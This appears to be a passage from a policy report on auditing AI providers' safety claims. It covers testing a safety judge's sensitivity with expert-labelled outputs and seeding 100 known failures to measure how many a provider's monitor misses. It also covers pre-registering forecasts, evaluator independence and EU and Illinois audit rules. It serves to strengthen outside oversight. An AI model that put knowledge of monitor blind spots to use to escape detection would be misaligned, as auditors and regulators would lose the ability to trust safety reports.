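An auditor without private data can still check the arithmetic, the formula and the units. Those checks alone would reveal the 30,000 in the invented submission. The auditor can also run new tests through the provider's public interface, but the results may not hold for the queries people send. Tests on public conversations, such as those in WildChat, are more realistic but give only a rough guide to real failure rates.

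The auditor can test the judge separately. Suppose the auditor sends the provider 1,000 outputs that human experts have labelled, 200 of them as harmful, and withholds the labels. If the judge flags 150 of the harmful outputs, its sensitivity is about 75%. The 800 safe outputs are too few to measure a very small false-positive rate, so people should also review the outputs that the judge flagged in the provider's own test.

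Access to the model's internals allows much stronger checks. Under the EU code, providers usually have to arrange outside evaluations before release, with access to logits and to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. An auditor with both could run importance sampling independently, using that version as the proposal model. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, the code protects outside evaluators from retaliation if they follow its conditions, and providers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

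The auditor can't use the public interface to find out what people ask, how often they ask it, or how often the released model fails. The provider could run the auditor's code on its private conversations and return only the counts. To check the counts, the auditor could secretly add 100 known failures to the conversations the provider monitors. If the number of reported failures rises by only 60, the monitor is missing about 40% of failures like those. The auditor would still have to trust that the provider ran the code on a random sample of all its traffic, unless someone with legal authority can inspect the system.

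The provider should also deposit its forecast with the auditor before release, together with the judge's instructions and the date of the comparison. The auditor can then check that nobody changed the forecast after seeing the results.

Payment can weaken an evaluator's independence. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the provider. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Even then, an evaluator might be lenient with a company to get hired again, so it's better for the regulator to choose the evaluator.

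External audits may become common before the Illinois requirement starts, because the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. A regulator that can't demand the nine items could encourage developers to promise them in their published safety frameworks. From 2028, Illinois auditors could then check whether developers kept the promise.
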